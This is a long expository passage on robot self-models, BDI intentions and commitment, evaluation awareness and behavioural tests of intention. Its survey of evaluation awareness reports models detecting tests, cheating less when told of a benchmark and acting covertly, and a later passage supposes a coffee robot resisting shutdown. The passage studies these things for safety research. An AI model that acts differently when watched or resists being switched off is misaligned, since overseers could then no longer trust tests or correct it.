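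This comparison shows that a language model alone lacks some of the required parts. It does not show that the team of agents works, because Hildebrandt rated designs on paper and had not yet evaluated a prototype. He describes the requirements as "proposed rather than validated". The rating for self-monitoring is especially generous, since he also calls it the hardest requirement. To check whether a system's confidence is justified, engineers need to know the right answers, which are available in a simulator but often not in live traffic. The system would also have to recognise situations beyond its competence. Agents can check one another, but if they all run on the same language model, they will probably make the same mistakes.

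Other requirements also remain partly open. Estimating a controller's workload may require biometric sensors in a real control room, and agents from different organisations may describe the same event in incompatible terms. A chain of language-model calls may be fast enough for a conflict four minutes away, but the rover has only three seconds to react to the worker in the aisle. Hildebrandt suggests switching to prepared responses and shorter reasoning when time is short, which resembles the fast reactive layers that robots already have.

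### What a robot has on record about itself

Rueß defines embodied systems as aware of both their operating context and themselves. For an engineer, a robot can be self-aware in this sense without an inner life, but it needs a *self-model*, a record of its own parts, abilities and condition that can be used by its rules.

Battery charge is the simplest case. Suppose the rover is at waypoint 6 with 20% charge, and its engineers want it to reach the exit with at least 10% left. Returning to the exit from waypoint 6 uses 10%. Going on to waypoint 7 uses 3%, and returning from there uses 12%. The rover would arrive with 10% if it turned back now but only 5% if it visited waypoint 7 first, so it should turn back. This calculation depends on the rover's beliefs about its consumption as well as its charge. If a worn wheel bearing has raised its consumption, it can run out of power even with an accurate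 battery gauge.

To predict how damage will affect its task, a robot needs a model of how its parts depend on one another. *Cognitive Architectures for Robust and Reliable Robotics* (Aguado, 2025) describes SysSelf, a framework that links components to capabilities, capabilities to goals, and goals to the value that people get from the robot. With a failing left motor, for example, the rover couldn't turn on the spot. It therefore couldn't reach the waypoints in the narrow aisles, and the patrol would leave some drums unchecked. A rover that can follow these links can report the problem before it sets off, whereas one that stores only "left motor: fault" couldn't report the effect on its patrol until it got stuck.

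Some robot architectures can also answer questions about the limits of their abilities. CRAM, a cognitive architecture for everyday manipulation tasks, logs its queries and the success or failure of its actions. It uses the log to answer questions such as whether it can achieve a goal, or whether an action failed because the robot did not see the object. If the robot is making a pancake and finds no egg, it can fetch one from the fridge. But Aguado notes that engineers have to model such adaptations in advance. SkiROS2, a platform for industrial robots, has no built-in way to work out why a plan failed.

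The egg illustrates another kind of self-knowledge, noticing that a needed fact or object is missing. Whether a system can do this depends on how its memory represents what it doesn't know. If the rover has no belief about an obstacle between waypoints 6 and 7, the aisle may be clear, or the scanner may never have covered it. Many logic-based programs treat a statement they cannot derive as false, so in both cases they would conclude that there is no obstacle and the rover would drive on. A safer design stores "clear", "blocked" and "unknown" as separate values, along with the time of the last scan. The four-rule patrol already does something similar for radiation, since a waypoint without a reading triggers an inspection. This works because somebody listed readings among the things the rover needs, and the rover won't look for a fact that nobody listed.

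Language-model agents have trouble with this sort of self-knowledge when they control a body. *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026) reports 31 exploratory episodes with a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot at two indoor sites. The agent often reasoned well over short stretches and recognised what it saw. It failed mostly at being aware of its own body, checking the results of its movements, and keeping track of places that had gone out of view. The drum-store rover would be failing to check a movement if it recorded "at waypoint 7" after sending the command, although its wheels had slipped and it never arrived.

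In one navigation episode in the same work, an agent searching for a fire extinguisher wrote that the goal might have been back near the first doorway. It kept searching ahead and stopped beside a different extinguisher, 34 metres from the goal. An inspector reading that note would have expected the agent to turn round. The agent had noticed its probable mistake, but nothing in its design made the note change its route. The first premise of the argument for readable agents, that readable beliefs cause behaviour, failed here.

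### Awareness of being tested

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. Berglund and colleagues warned in 2023 that models could undermine tests they are able to detect. In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, part of which measures whether models can tell tests from real use, given short excerpts. Models have since become much better at this, and laboratories now report on it in their *system cards*, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

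*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a classification by Needham and colleagues (2025) of the cues that can reveal a test to a model. The model may react to the format, such as multiple-choice questions, recognise a well-known benchmark from its training data, or work out from the context that somebody is probing a particular ability. Removing the multiple-choice format is easy, but it is much harder to make an invented office look real when it contains invented emails and a convenient temptation.

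The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models whether a transcript comes from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed the transcripts to 12 models and asked each model up to five questions per transcript, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark. A transcript's score is the share of answers that amount to "test". The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

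Part of this ability may just be sensitivity to style. Li and colleagues found that the identity of the model that wrote a real-use transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. All the models they compared on this point rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. A set of questions that suits one model family can also lower another's measured AUROC by up to 0.08. A model that can recognize a test when asked may never consider the possibility unprompted.

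Researchers therefore also read the reasoning that models write before they answer. Li and colleagues cite figures from the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mentioned the possibility of a test in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. Forkast reports that the evaluation company Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from the newer GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Such percentages depend heavily on the test cases and on what counts as a mention. Under the grading instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, even a tentative remark such as "this might be a test" counts. Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

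Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can look for signs that it recognizes a test, even when its output doesn't mention one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, on the activity of six models. At the best layer, the probes separated test prompts from real-use prompts with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. The information is therefore present in the network, but this result doesn't show that the network uses it.

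Anthropic's measurement for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also tries to capture whether the model acts on its awareness of being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript of a safety audit, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the system card's finding that 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives almost no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This omission is serious because a model that behaves better in tests than in deployment calls for a different response from one that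 behaves worse.

### How this weakens tests as evidence

Safety tests are useful because behaviour in a test is evidence of behaviour in use. Evaluation awareness makes this evidence unreliable if models recognise tests without prompting, this recognition changes their behaviour, and testers cannot correct for the change.

There is now good evidence that models recognise tests unprompted. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' reasoning in a test of whether they respect warnings with their reasoning in similar situations from real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) reports that Neo Research found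 the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The effect on behaviour is less consistent. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding one sentence that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results tentative, and they come from a single environment. The added sentence may also have worked as a hint to behave well. In an experiment described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, researchers removed remarks about being evaluated from a model's reasoning, and its covert behaviour increased.

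However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. This would explain why one Claude model changed its behaviour sharply and its predecessor hardly did. A high rate of recognition alone therefore does not show how misleading a test is.

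Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. People usually fear the opposite, that models behave better when tested. Models respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about warnings, but in only 22.8% when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

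Testers cannot correct models' scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because the gap ranges from 10 to 37 points in one study and runs the other way in peralice's experiment. More realistic tests help to some extent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a method that replays real conversations with a new model, and finds rates of evaluation awareness similar to those in real use. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can still reveal to a model that it is in a replay, and that the next generation of models may recognise a test setting that the current one does not.

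The argument therefore succeeds against treating a test score as the failure rate to expect in use. It is weaker against using tests to compare models, because models that did better in OpenAI's test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. The laboratories accept at least part of the argument. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tells readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the findings on evaluation awareness, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

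### Could a robot tell that it is being tested?

All these measurements come from conversations, text prompts and software tasks. Direct evidence about robots appears to be missing. No established figure exists for how often a robot's controller recognises a test or how much its behaviour changes when it does.

Robots may also be able to recognise when they are being tested. *Building a Scalable, Reproducible, Evaluatable, and Closed-Loop Simulation Environment Foundation* (2026) describes how simulation is becoming standard infrastructure for checking the safety of robots. A simulated store differs from a real one in its lighting, textures, sensor noise and physics, and these differences may be far more obvious than the cues that language models pick up in text. Many new robots also use a vision-language model as their planner, and the planner could retain that model's ability to recognise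 tests.

The effect of test awareness on behavior would be harder to measure in robots than in text models, because robots also behave differently in simulation for unrelated reasons. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) tested navigation systems on a physical robot in ten real scenes and found a substantial gap between simulated and real performance. Suppose a rover stops for 99% of simulated workers but only 90% of real ones. It may have behaved better in simulation because its network detected a test, but it is more likely that the real scanner is noisier or the real floor is slippery. A probe of the network's activity would not settle the question, because simulated and real images look different enough for the probe to separate them easily, whether or not the network represents anything about tests.

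A better experiment would keep the body and surroundings fixed and change only the information about testing, as peralice did with a single sentence. Engineers could run the same rover in the same aisle with the same worker, and tell its planner on half the runs that an inspection was under way. This would work only for robots that take instructions in language, and it would measure how being told about a test affects the robot, not whether the robot would notice one by itself.

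One advantage of robots is that people can test them where they will work. An unannounced trial in the real drum store offers few clues that it is a trial. But nobody will ask a worker to walk backwards into the path of an unproven machine. Testers would use a dummy or a simulator for that case, and tests of the most dangerous situations will usually be the most artificial for the same reason.

Physical machines can behave differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen diesel cars contained software that used signals such as steering-wheel position and speed to detect an emissions test, and turned on full emission controls only during the test. Engineers wrote this behaviour deliberately, whereas the concern with language models is that training produces it without anyone intending it.

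Explicit rules offer some protection here. None of the four rules in the small drum-store patrol mentions a test, an inspector or a simulator, so anyone can confirm by reading them that the rover's decisions do not depend on being tested. A larger rule set could detect a test indirectly from facts that look harmless, as Volkswagen's cars did from the position of the steering wheel. The code that detected the test was explicit, but outsiders had not been able to inspect it, so it took emissions measurements on the road to expose the cars.

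## Intentions, goals and the wishes of the people in charge

A rover that detects a worker backing into its path still has to decide what to do about its patrol. It can wait, take another aisle or leave waypoint 7 for tomorrow. The choice depends on what people have asked for, how the rover ranks outcomes, and what it has already committed to doing. Writers on robots use "intent" for nearly all of these, so they are easy to confuse.

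### Five terms for one patrol

At 3 p.m. the supervisor of the drum store tells the rover to get a reading from every waypoint before the shift ends at 5 p.m. Five different things are now in play:

| Term | Meaning | In the drum store |
|---|---|---|
| Stated intent | What a person has told the system to achieve | "A reading from every waypoint by 5 p.m." |
| Goal | A state of affairs the agent would like to bring about | A reading from 7, a reading from 12, at least 10% battery at the exit |
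| Utility | A number for how good an outcome is | 10 points per reading, minus 1 point per minute near a hot drum |
| Plan | A recipe for reaching a goal | Drive to the waypoint, stop, take a reading |
| Intention | A goal or plan to which the agent has committed itself | Inspect waypoint 7 next |

When nothing goes wrong, the supervisor's intent and the rover's goals and intentions fit together so well that nobody needs to tell them apart. At 4:30, the battery is down to 20% and the rover turns back. The supervisor's stated intent hasn't changed, and getting the missing readings is still one of the rover's goals, but its intention is now to reach the exit, which nobody asked it to do. The plan for going home was in its library all afternoon, but became part of an intention only when the rover turned back.

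An agent's intention can also differ from the option with the highest utility. If a drum at waypoint 12 starts to leak, a reading there may become worth 50 points, but a rover already on its way to waypoint 7 may keep going until something makes it reconsider. A forecast of its next stop based on utilities alone will then be wrong.

### Why a strong desire is not enough

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that intentions have a role that beliefs and desires can't fill. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) summarises his account as one in which beliefs and desires lead to an intention, which directly causes the action.

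Someone can want to spend Saturday at the beach and also want to spend it at home, and she can weigh these competing desires all week. Once she decides on the beach, she normally stops weighing them. The decision raises new questions, such as which train to take. It also rules out conflicting plans, so she turns down lunch in town on Saturday without comparing it with the beach. If she misses the train, she looks for another one.

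A rover that commits to taking a reading at waypoint 7 needs a route there. It should reject a software update that would immobilise it for the next ten minutes, and it should try the reading again if the detector fails to respond. Merely wanting a reading from waypoint 7 would not require any of this, since the rover also wants one from waypoint 12.

An intention is different from an agent's strongest desire. If they were the same, a rover that desired two readings equally would have either no intention or two. The rover needs to choose one reading and then treat that choice as settled when it plans.

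Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) argued that agents need commitment because working out the best action takes time, and the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its reasoning. They allowed that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power might recalculate at every instant, which a real agent can't do. If the rover could, commitment would be useless when 7 was still the best choice, since the rover would go there anyway, and would make it do the wrong thing when 7 no longer was.

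This answer makes commitment a practical matter, and it suggests that an agent with a faster processor should need less of it. But commitment also makes an agent more predictable, which is useful even with faster hardware. If the display shows that the rover is committed to 7, a worker can plan to use the aisle by 12. Nowaczyk makes the same point about software agents, which are more predictable if they stick to their intentions while conditions hold than if they replan at every disturbance.

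### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, formalized this picture in logic, defining intention as a kind of *persistent goal*. An agent has a persistent goal when it believes that something is not yet true, has chosen a future in which that becomes true, and will not give up the goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, or the reason for the goal is gone. For an intention, the agent must also expect to achieve the goal through its own action, so achieving it by accident doesn't count.

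The standard test case for such a definition is a visit to the dentist. A patient intends to have a tooth filled and fully expects it to hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. Every future she regards as possible and has chosen contains both the filling and the pain, so a definition based only on chosen futures could not distinguish what she intends from what she only expects.

An agent persists in pursuing what it intends, but not the side effects it only expects. Suppose a patient who is having a tooth filled expects it to hurt, and the dentist mentions a new anaesthetic. She stops expecting the pain at once, although it has neither happened nor become impossible. She will go back if the filling falls out, but not because the treatment turned out to be painless.

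The definition has a gap. If a patient wants a filling and could never be persuaded that fillings don't hurt, then by this definition the pain is also a persistent goal, because it lasts exactly as long as the goal of getting the filling. That seems wrong, since how firmly she believes that fillings hurt should have no bearing on what she is trying to achieve.

The distinction between intending an effect and only expecting it matters for machines because intentions guide which actions an agent looks for and which it rules out. Driving to waypoint 7 wears the rover's tyres, and the rover may well believe this. If its software treated tyre wear as intended, it would look for ways to cause it and reject a smoother route as incompatible with its plans.

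### The BDI agent

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff wanted a theory that engineers could build from. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) argues that a machine in a changing world needs separate stores for beliefs, desires and intentions. It needs beliefs because no single sensor reading shows the whole situation, and desires because people ask it for several things at once, not all of them compatible. It needs intentions because the world can change while it is calculating or acting. Decision theory would make it choose again after every change, which takes too long, while an ordinary program would run to the end whatever happened.

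Their logic represents each store as a set of possible worlds, and each world as a tree of possible futures. If the rover doesn't know whether the aisle to 7 is clear, it has two belief worlds, one where the aisle is clear and one where it is blocked. Each tree branches according to what the rover might do. The desire worlds contain only the branches that achieve something the rover wants, and the intention worlds contain only the best of those. The agent believes whatever holds in all its belief worlds and intends whatever holds in all its intention worlds.

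Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic notion rather than defining it in terms of goals, so they handle the dentist example differently. In the versions of their logic that suit this case, the intention worlds must overlap with the belief worlds but may also include others. The patient can therefore have an intention world in which the filling is painless, even though she believes fillings always hurt. Pain then doesn't hold in all her intention worlds, so she doesn't intend it. An agent does still intend every strict logical consequence of its intentions. For example, an agent that intends to be at waypoint 7 also intends to be at waypoint 7 or on the moon.

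The program that runs a BDI agent repeats seven steps. Here the rover has just recorded a green reading at waypoint 6:

1. *Generate options.* The agent reads its queue of events, finds the green reading, and lists what it could do about it: inspect 7 or inspect 12.
2. *Deliberate.* It selects one or more of the options. Waypoint 7 is nearer, so it selects that.
3. *Update intentions.* It adds "inspect 7" to its intentions.
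4. *Execute.* It carries out one basic action, such as sending "move to waypoint 7" to the path planner.
5. *Collect events.* News from outside joins the queue, for example that the scanner has found an obstacle.
6. *Drop what has succeeded.* If the reading from 7 has arrived, the agent deletes the goal and the intention.
7. *Drop what has become impossible.* If the agent now believes that no route leads to 7, it deletes the intention, and the next cycle can turn to 12.

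Steps 6 and 7 control commitment in a BDI agent, because an intention stays until one of them removes it. Soar, by contrast, automatically removes a proposal when the reasons for it no longer hold.

The loop is an idealisation, because reasoning with the full logic could take unlimited time. Rao and Georgeff's working systems were simpler. They stored beliefs only as simple facts about the present, such as "the aisle is blocked", and could not represent "either this aisle or the next is blocked". Each plan in the library had a triggering event, a precondition and a body of steps. The program stored each intention as a stack, with "patrol the store" at the bottom, "inspect 7" above it and "drive to the corner" on top. Reading down the stack gives the reason for each step, which helps explain the agent's behaviour.

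Rao (1996) acknowledged a large gap between theory and practice. Reasoning in the logics was so complex that programmers had turned belief, desire and intention into ordinary data structures, so a theorem about the logic does not yet apply to the rover's software. The model is still used. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, report dozens of new frameworks every year that combine it with machine learning. Hadjiliasi and Nisiotis (2026), in *CEAA*, use it in a design for characters in virtual worlds.

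### Blind, single-minded and open-minded agents

An intention lasts until the agent drops it, so a forecast based on the intention also needs the dropping rule. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguished three such rules:

- A *blindly committed* agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded.
- A *single-minded* agent also drops it when it no longer believes success is possible.
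- An *open-minded* agent also drops it when it no longer wants the result.

The single-minded rule looks like this in their logic:

INTEND(AF p) → A[ INTEND(AF p) U ( BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(EF p) ) ]

A stands for "in every possible future", E for "in at least one", F for "at some point" and U for "until". The formula means that if the agent intends p to come true at some point in every possible future, then in every possible future it keeps intending this until it believes that p is true or no longer believes that p can come true.

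OASIS, an air traffic system that Rao and Georgeff described while it was on trial at Sydney airport, used one agent for each arriving aircraft and a sequencing agent to fix the landing order. The sequencing agent kept to its order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. If the wind shifted but every aircraft could still arrive on schedule, the agent did not recalculate. Controllers would presumably prefer this to an order that changed whenever the wind did.

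If someone leaves a pallet across the only aisle to 7 in the drum store, a blindly committed rover disregards the scanner and keeps trying until its battery is flat. A single-minded rover gives up on 7 and goes elsewhere.

Suppose now that the aisle is clear and the supervisor cancels the inspection of 7. The single-minded rover carries on, because it has not yet succeeded and success is still possible. Only the open-minded rover stops, and only if the cancellation removes the goal from its store. Single-minded commitment is therefore a poor default for a machine that people supervise, unless a separate stop command can override it. Rao and Georgeff preferred to let engineers choose a strategy for each application.

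### How often should an agent think again?

In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff measured how commitment to a plan affects an agent's performance. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles, where holes appear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. They varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took, and expressed the agent's score as a share of the points available. They compared *bold* agents, which completed their current plan before reconsidering, with *cautious* agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity.

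Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent their time rethinking plans that were still fine. When the world changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, particularly if planning took little time. They noticed when a hole had gone and took advantage of new ones.

Invented figures for the rover show why the result depends on the rate of change. Suppose a trip has ten legs of 5 seconds each and deliberating takes 2 seconds. A bold rover deliberates once and arrives after 52 seconds. A cautious rover deliberates before every leg and arrives after 70. On some trips, the errand becomes pointless after the third leg because a worker has just taken the reading by hand. The bold rover still drives to the end and is free for another errand after 52 seconds, while the cautious one is free after 21. Caution therefore adds 18 seconds to an undisturbed trip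 and saves 31 on a disturbed one, so it saves time on average only if more than about 37% of trips are disturbed.

Both policies do worse than a third, in which the rover deliberates once but stops as soon as it learns that the errand is pointless. With this policy, it takes 52 seconds on an undisturbed trip and 17 on a disturbed one. Kinny and Georgeff likewise found that bold agents improved when they replanned as soon as their target hole disappeared.

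The agents in these experiments could see the whole grid without effort, which no robot can do. A rover that reconsiders its plan only when something important happens needs sensors that can detect the event and an engineer who has already listed which events are important. The experiments also fixed each agent's policy in advance, but a real store may be calm in the morning and hectic in the afternoon, so one policy may not suit the whole day.

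Nowaczyk applies the same scheme to agents built on generative models. The model may draft a plan, but separate software decides when the draft becomes a commitment, checks whether conditions still support it, and limits how often the agent may replan. An observer can use the agent's current plan to predict what it will do in the next minute only to the extent that these limits hold, because a very cautious agent can display an accurate intention and replace it a second later.

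### Intents that people declare

When engineers call a system "intent-driven", they usually mean the intents of the people it serves. Rueß wants people to express the outcomes they want as goals with utilities, so that the system can compare solutions and even set its own goals to raise total utility. Makers of communication networks already use the term for equipment that predicts faults and makes repairs to maintain a promised level of service.

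An intent-driven system's goals can change while it is running, so it has to detect and resolve conflicts between them itself. In conventional software projects, engineers settle conflicting requirements before they write the program. The conflicting goals may come from people who have never spoken to each other. In Rueß's example, one party wants high-quality service and another wants to use few resources. He describes resolving such conflicts either with explicit weights for the importance of each intent or with utilities that determine the preferred compromise.

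The drum store can have the same quarrel. The radiation officer wants readings from as many of the 12 waypoints as possible. The maintenance manager wants the rover to use as little battery as possible. The rover has three routes to choose from. It scores coverage as the share of waypoints read and saving as the share of the battery left unused, then adds the two using a weight for coverage and the remainder for saving:

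| Route | Coverage | Saving | Total with coverage weighted 0.7 | Weighted 0.5 | Weighted 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 waypoints | 1.00 | 0.40 | **0.820** | 0.700 | 0.520 |
| 9 waypoints, skipping the far aisle | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.735 | **0.725** | 0.710 |
| 3 waypoints near the exit | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.445 | 0.575 | **0.770** |

Each route scores best under one of the weights. Even if the officer and the manager had both stated their wishes clearly, nobody could predict the route from those statements alone. Whoever sets the weight therefore decides whether the far aisle gets a reading.

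The scale used for savings also matters. If an engineer rescales them so that the route that saves the most scores 1 and the one that saves the least scores 0, then at a weight of 0.7 the nine-waypoint route beats the full patrol by 0.705 to 0.700, even though nobody's wishes have changed. The engineer could easily make this change while tidying up the code and never mention it to the officer.

Some wishes should be strict requirements rather than terms in such a sum. If regulations require a reading from every drum, the rover should discard the two shorter routes before comparing the rest, because otherwise a large enough saving could outweigh a missed drum. If the manager also forbids it to use more than half its battery, no route meets both requirements. The rover should then report the conflict and leave the decision to someone with the authority to make it.

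Rueß also wants embodied systems to recognise intents that people have not stated, as when a household robot anticipates what its owner wants. This is convenient, but an inferred intent is a belief about a person and can be false. An accurate log would record what a supervisor asked for separately from what the supervisor probably wants.

### Intentions without a label

Many current agents have no data structure called "intention". Agiollo and Omicini object to "eliminativism", their term for treating notions such as belief and intention as unnecessary once a learned model can perform the task. People still want to know whether a robot that carries a lid towards a drum is trying to close the drum. It is better to ask which outcomes affect the agent's choices, because a label alone would not settle the question.

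Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, defined intention by supposing that the outcome of an action is guaranteed whatever the agent does. If some alternative action would then be at least as good for the agent, the outcome was its reason for acting, and the agent intended to affect it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refined this definition and illustrated it with a man called Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process.

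Suppose the payout is worth 100 to Bob, the garage is worth 30, and he doesn't care about the car. Burning the garage gives him 70, and leaving it alone gives him 0.

- *Guarantee the payout.* Leaving the garage alone now gives him 100, which beats 70. He no longer has a reason to start the fire, so he intended to collect the money.
- *Guarantee that the car is destroyed.* Leaving the garage alone still gives him 0, and he would start the fire anyway. The loss of the car was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

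The test also correctly implies that the dentist's patient intends to have her tooth mended but does not intend the pain. She would stay at home if the tooth were certain to be mended anyway, but she would still go if the pain were certain anyway.

An unintended effect can still be unacceptable. Ward and colleagues' definition covers what lawyers call direct intent but leaves out indirect intent, which extends to the almost certain side effects of pursuing a goal. Under this definition, a rover that crushes a cable every time it drives to 7 doesn't intend to crush it, but its engineers still have to stop it from doing so.

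An agent can also act for several reasons, none of them sufficient alone. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine Louis, who plants a bomb and gains 50 from each of two deaths, but has a one-in-five chance of a prison term that lowers his payoff by 200. Planting the bomb is therefore worth 60 on average. If one death were guaranteed whatever he did, doing nothing would be worth only 50 and he would still plant it, but if both were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he wouldn't. Under their definition, the intended outcomes are the smallest set that removes the motive when guaranteed, so Louis intended both deaths.

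Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome can depend on which events the model treats as separate. In one version of the trolley problem, a person diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop where it will hit a man and stop before it reaches five others. The person intended the man's death if the model merges the hit and the death into one event, but intended only the hit if the model separates them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this dependence. An investigator who reports what a robot intended should therefore also report which events the model treats as separate.

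Ward and colleagues found a further problem with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which identifies the outcome an agent intends as the best one it considers possible. Suppose a video recommender scores highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, which the recommender cannot influence. Under this definition, it intends the user to watch only in the cases where the user falls asleep. Ward and colleagues instead guarantee the outcome only in the circumstances where it helps explain the agent's choice. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was a cause of that outcome according to the agent's own model of the world.

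The definition also covers means. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and run the machine, because it would skip either step if the result were guaranteed. If delivering the coffee requires resisting being switched off, the robot intends that too, even though the request did not mention it.

All this requires access to the agent's beliefs and utilities, which aren't directly visible in a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural test, which is to bring about the outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does. They applied it to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin that normally lies at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of an agent trained on the normal layout, it still carried on to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its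 reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, so it passed the test.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. When asked whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, it urged the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get the user medical attention. When they instructed it to make the user say "banana", it stopped hinting once the user said "banana" but continued when the user said "apple". These are demonstrations on single conversations, but anyone can repeat them on a current model using only prompts.

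In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. It is at least as likely that the added sentence alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about, so the test changed the information GPT-4 had as well as the outcome.

Robots would have this problem more often. Testers could check whether a robot intends to close the drum by putting a lid on it beforehand. If the robot still makes the closing movements, closing the drum was probably not its reason for making them. If it stops, it may have recognised that the job was done, or it may never have seen a closed drum in training and have no learned response to one.

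The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat passes because it turns off the furnace when something else warms the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems. They show that it matches the definition based on beliefs and utilities only for agents that respond optimally to every change. It is unclear whether language models come close enough to this.

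Even if a robot passes the test convincingly, the result shows only what it is trying to do now. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future, and Bratman's commitments are mostly intentions for the future. A controller that chooses afresh from every camera image could be trying to close the drum at each moment, then abandon the task halfway through because something else came into view. To predict what a robot will do beyond its next movement, we need it to have a commitment, and we need to know the rule by which it drops that commitment. A BDI agent has both in its program. A single network may have learned something similar in training, but testers would have to interrupt it many times, in many ways, to find out.

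## Predicting and explaining an agent from its beliefs and intentions

A worker in the drum store watches the rover finish at waypoint 6 and expects it to drive to waypoint 7. She has never seen its program. She knows only that it collects radiation readings and that 7 is the nearest waypoint without one, and she assumes it will act sensibly. If the rover also stores its beliefs and intentions where she can read them, she should be able to predict its next move more reliably, but only if they control its behaviour.

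### Forecasts without looking inside

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, called the worker's method the *intentional stance* and used a chess computer to compare it with two others. Someone who takes the *physical stance* works out what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopeless for predicting a chess move, but it works for predicting that an unplugged machine will do nothing. Someone who takes the *design stance* predicts the move by working through the program's instructions, assuming that no part breaks down. An opponent who takes the intentional stance works out which move is most rational given the computer's goals and information, and expects the computer to make it.

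In Dennett's view, we can predict the computer's move without deciding whether it really has beliefs. An opponent who talks about its "information store" will predict the same move as one who talks about its beliefs. The stance is justified because its predictions usually come true, as they do for a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another.

The intentional stance assumes a well-designed agent, so it cannot be used to anticipate a design flaw. Its failed predictions are also easy to explain away. Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people first revise their view of what the agent knew or wanted, and only later doubt that it is rational. If the rover heads for the exit, the worker may decide that it believes its battery is low or that it has detected a leaking drum, and either belief would explain what she saw.

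With access to the rover's memory, she can look up which belief it had. She can also predict when the rover will act foolishly. For example, the small Soar rule set described earlier had no rule for going home after a red reading. From the intentional stance, she would expect the rover to get away from the hot drum, but she can see from the rules that it will stay. In Dennett's terms, she has moved to the design stance while still talking about beliefs and goals.

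However, a stored statement may play no part in what the machine does. Dennett imagined a sheik who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English. The sheik has the information in one sense, but it can't guide anything he does.

### A variable named "intention"

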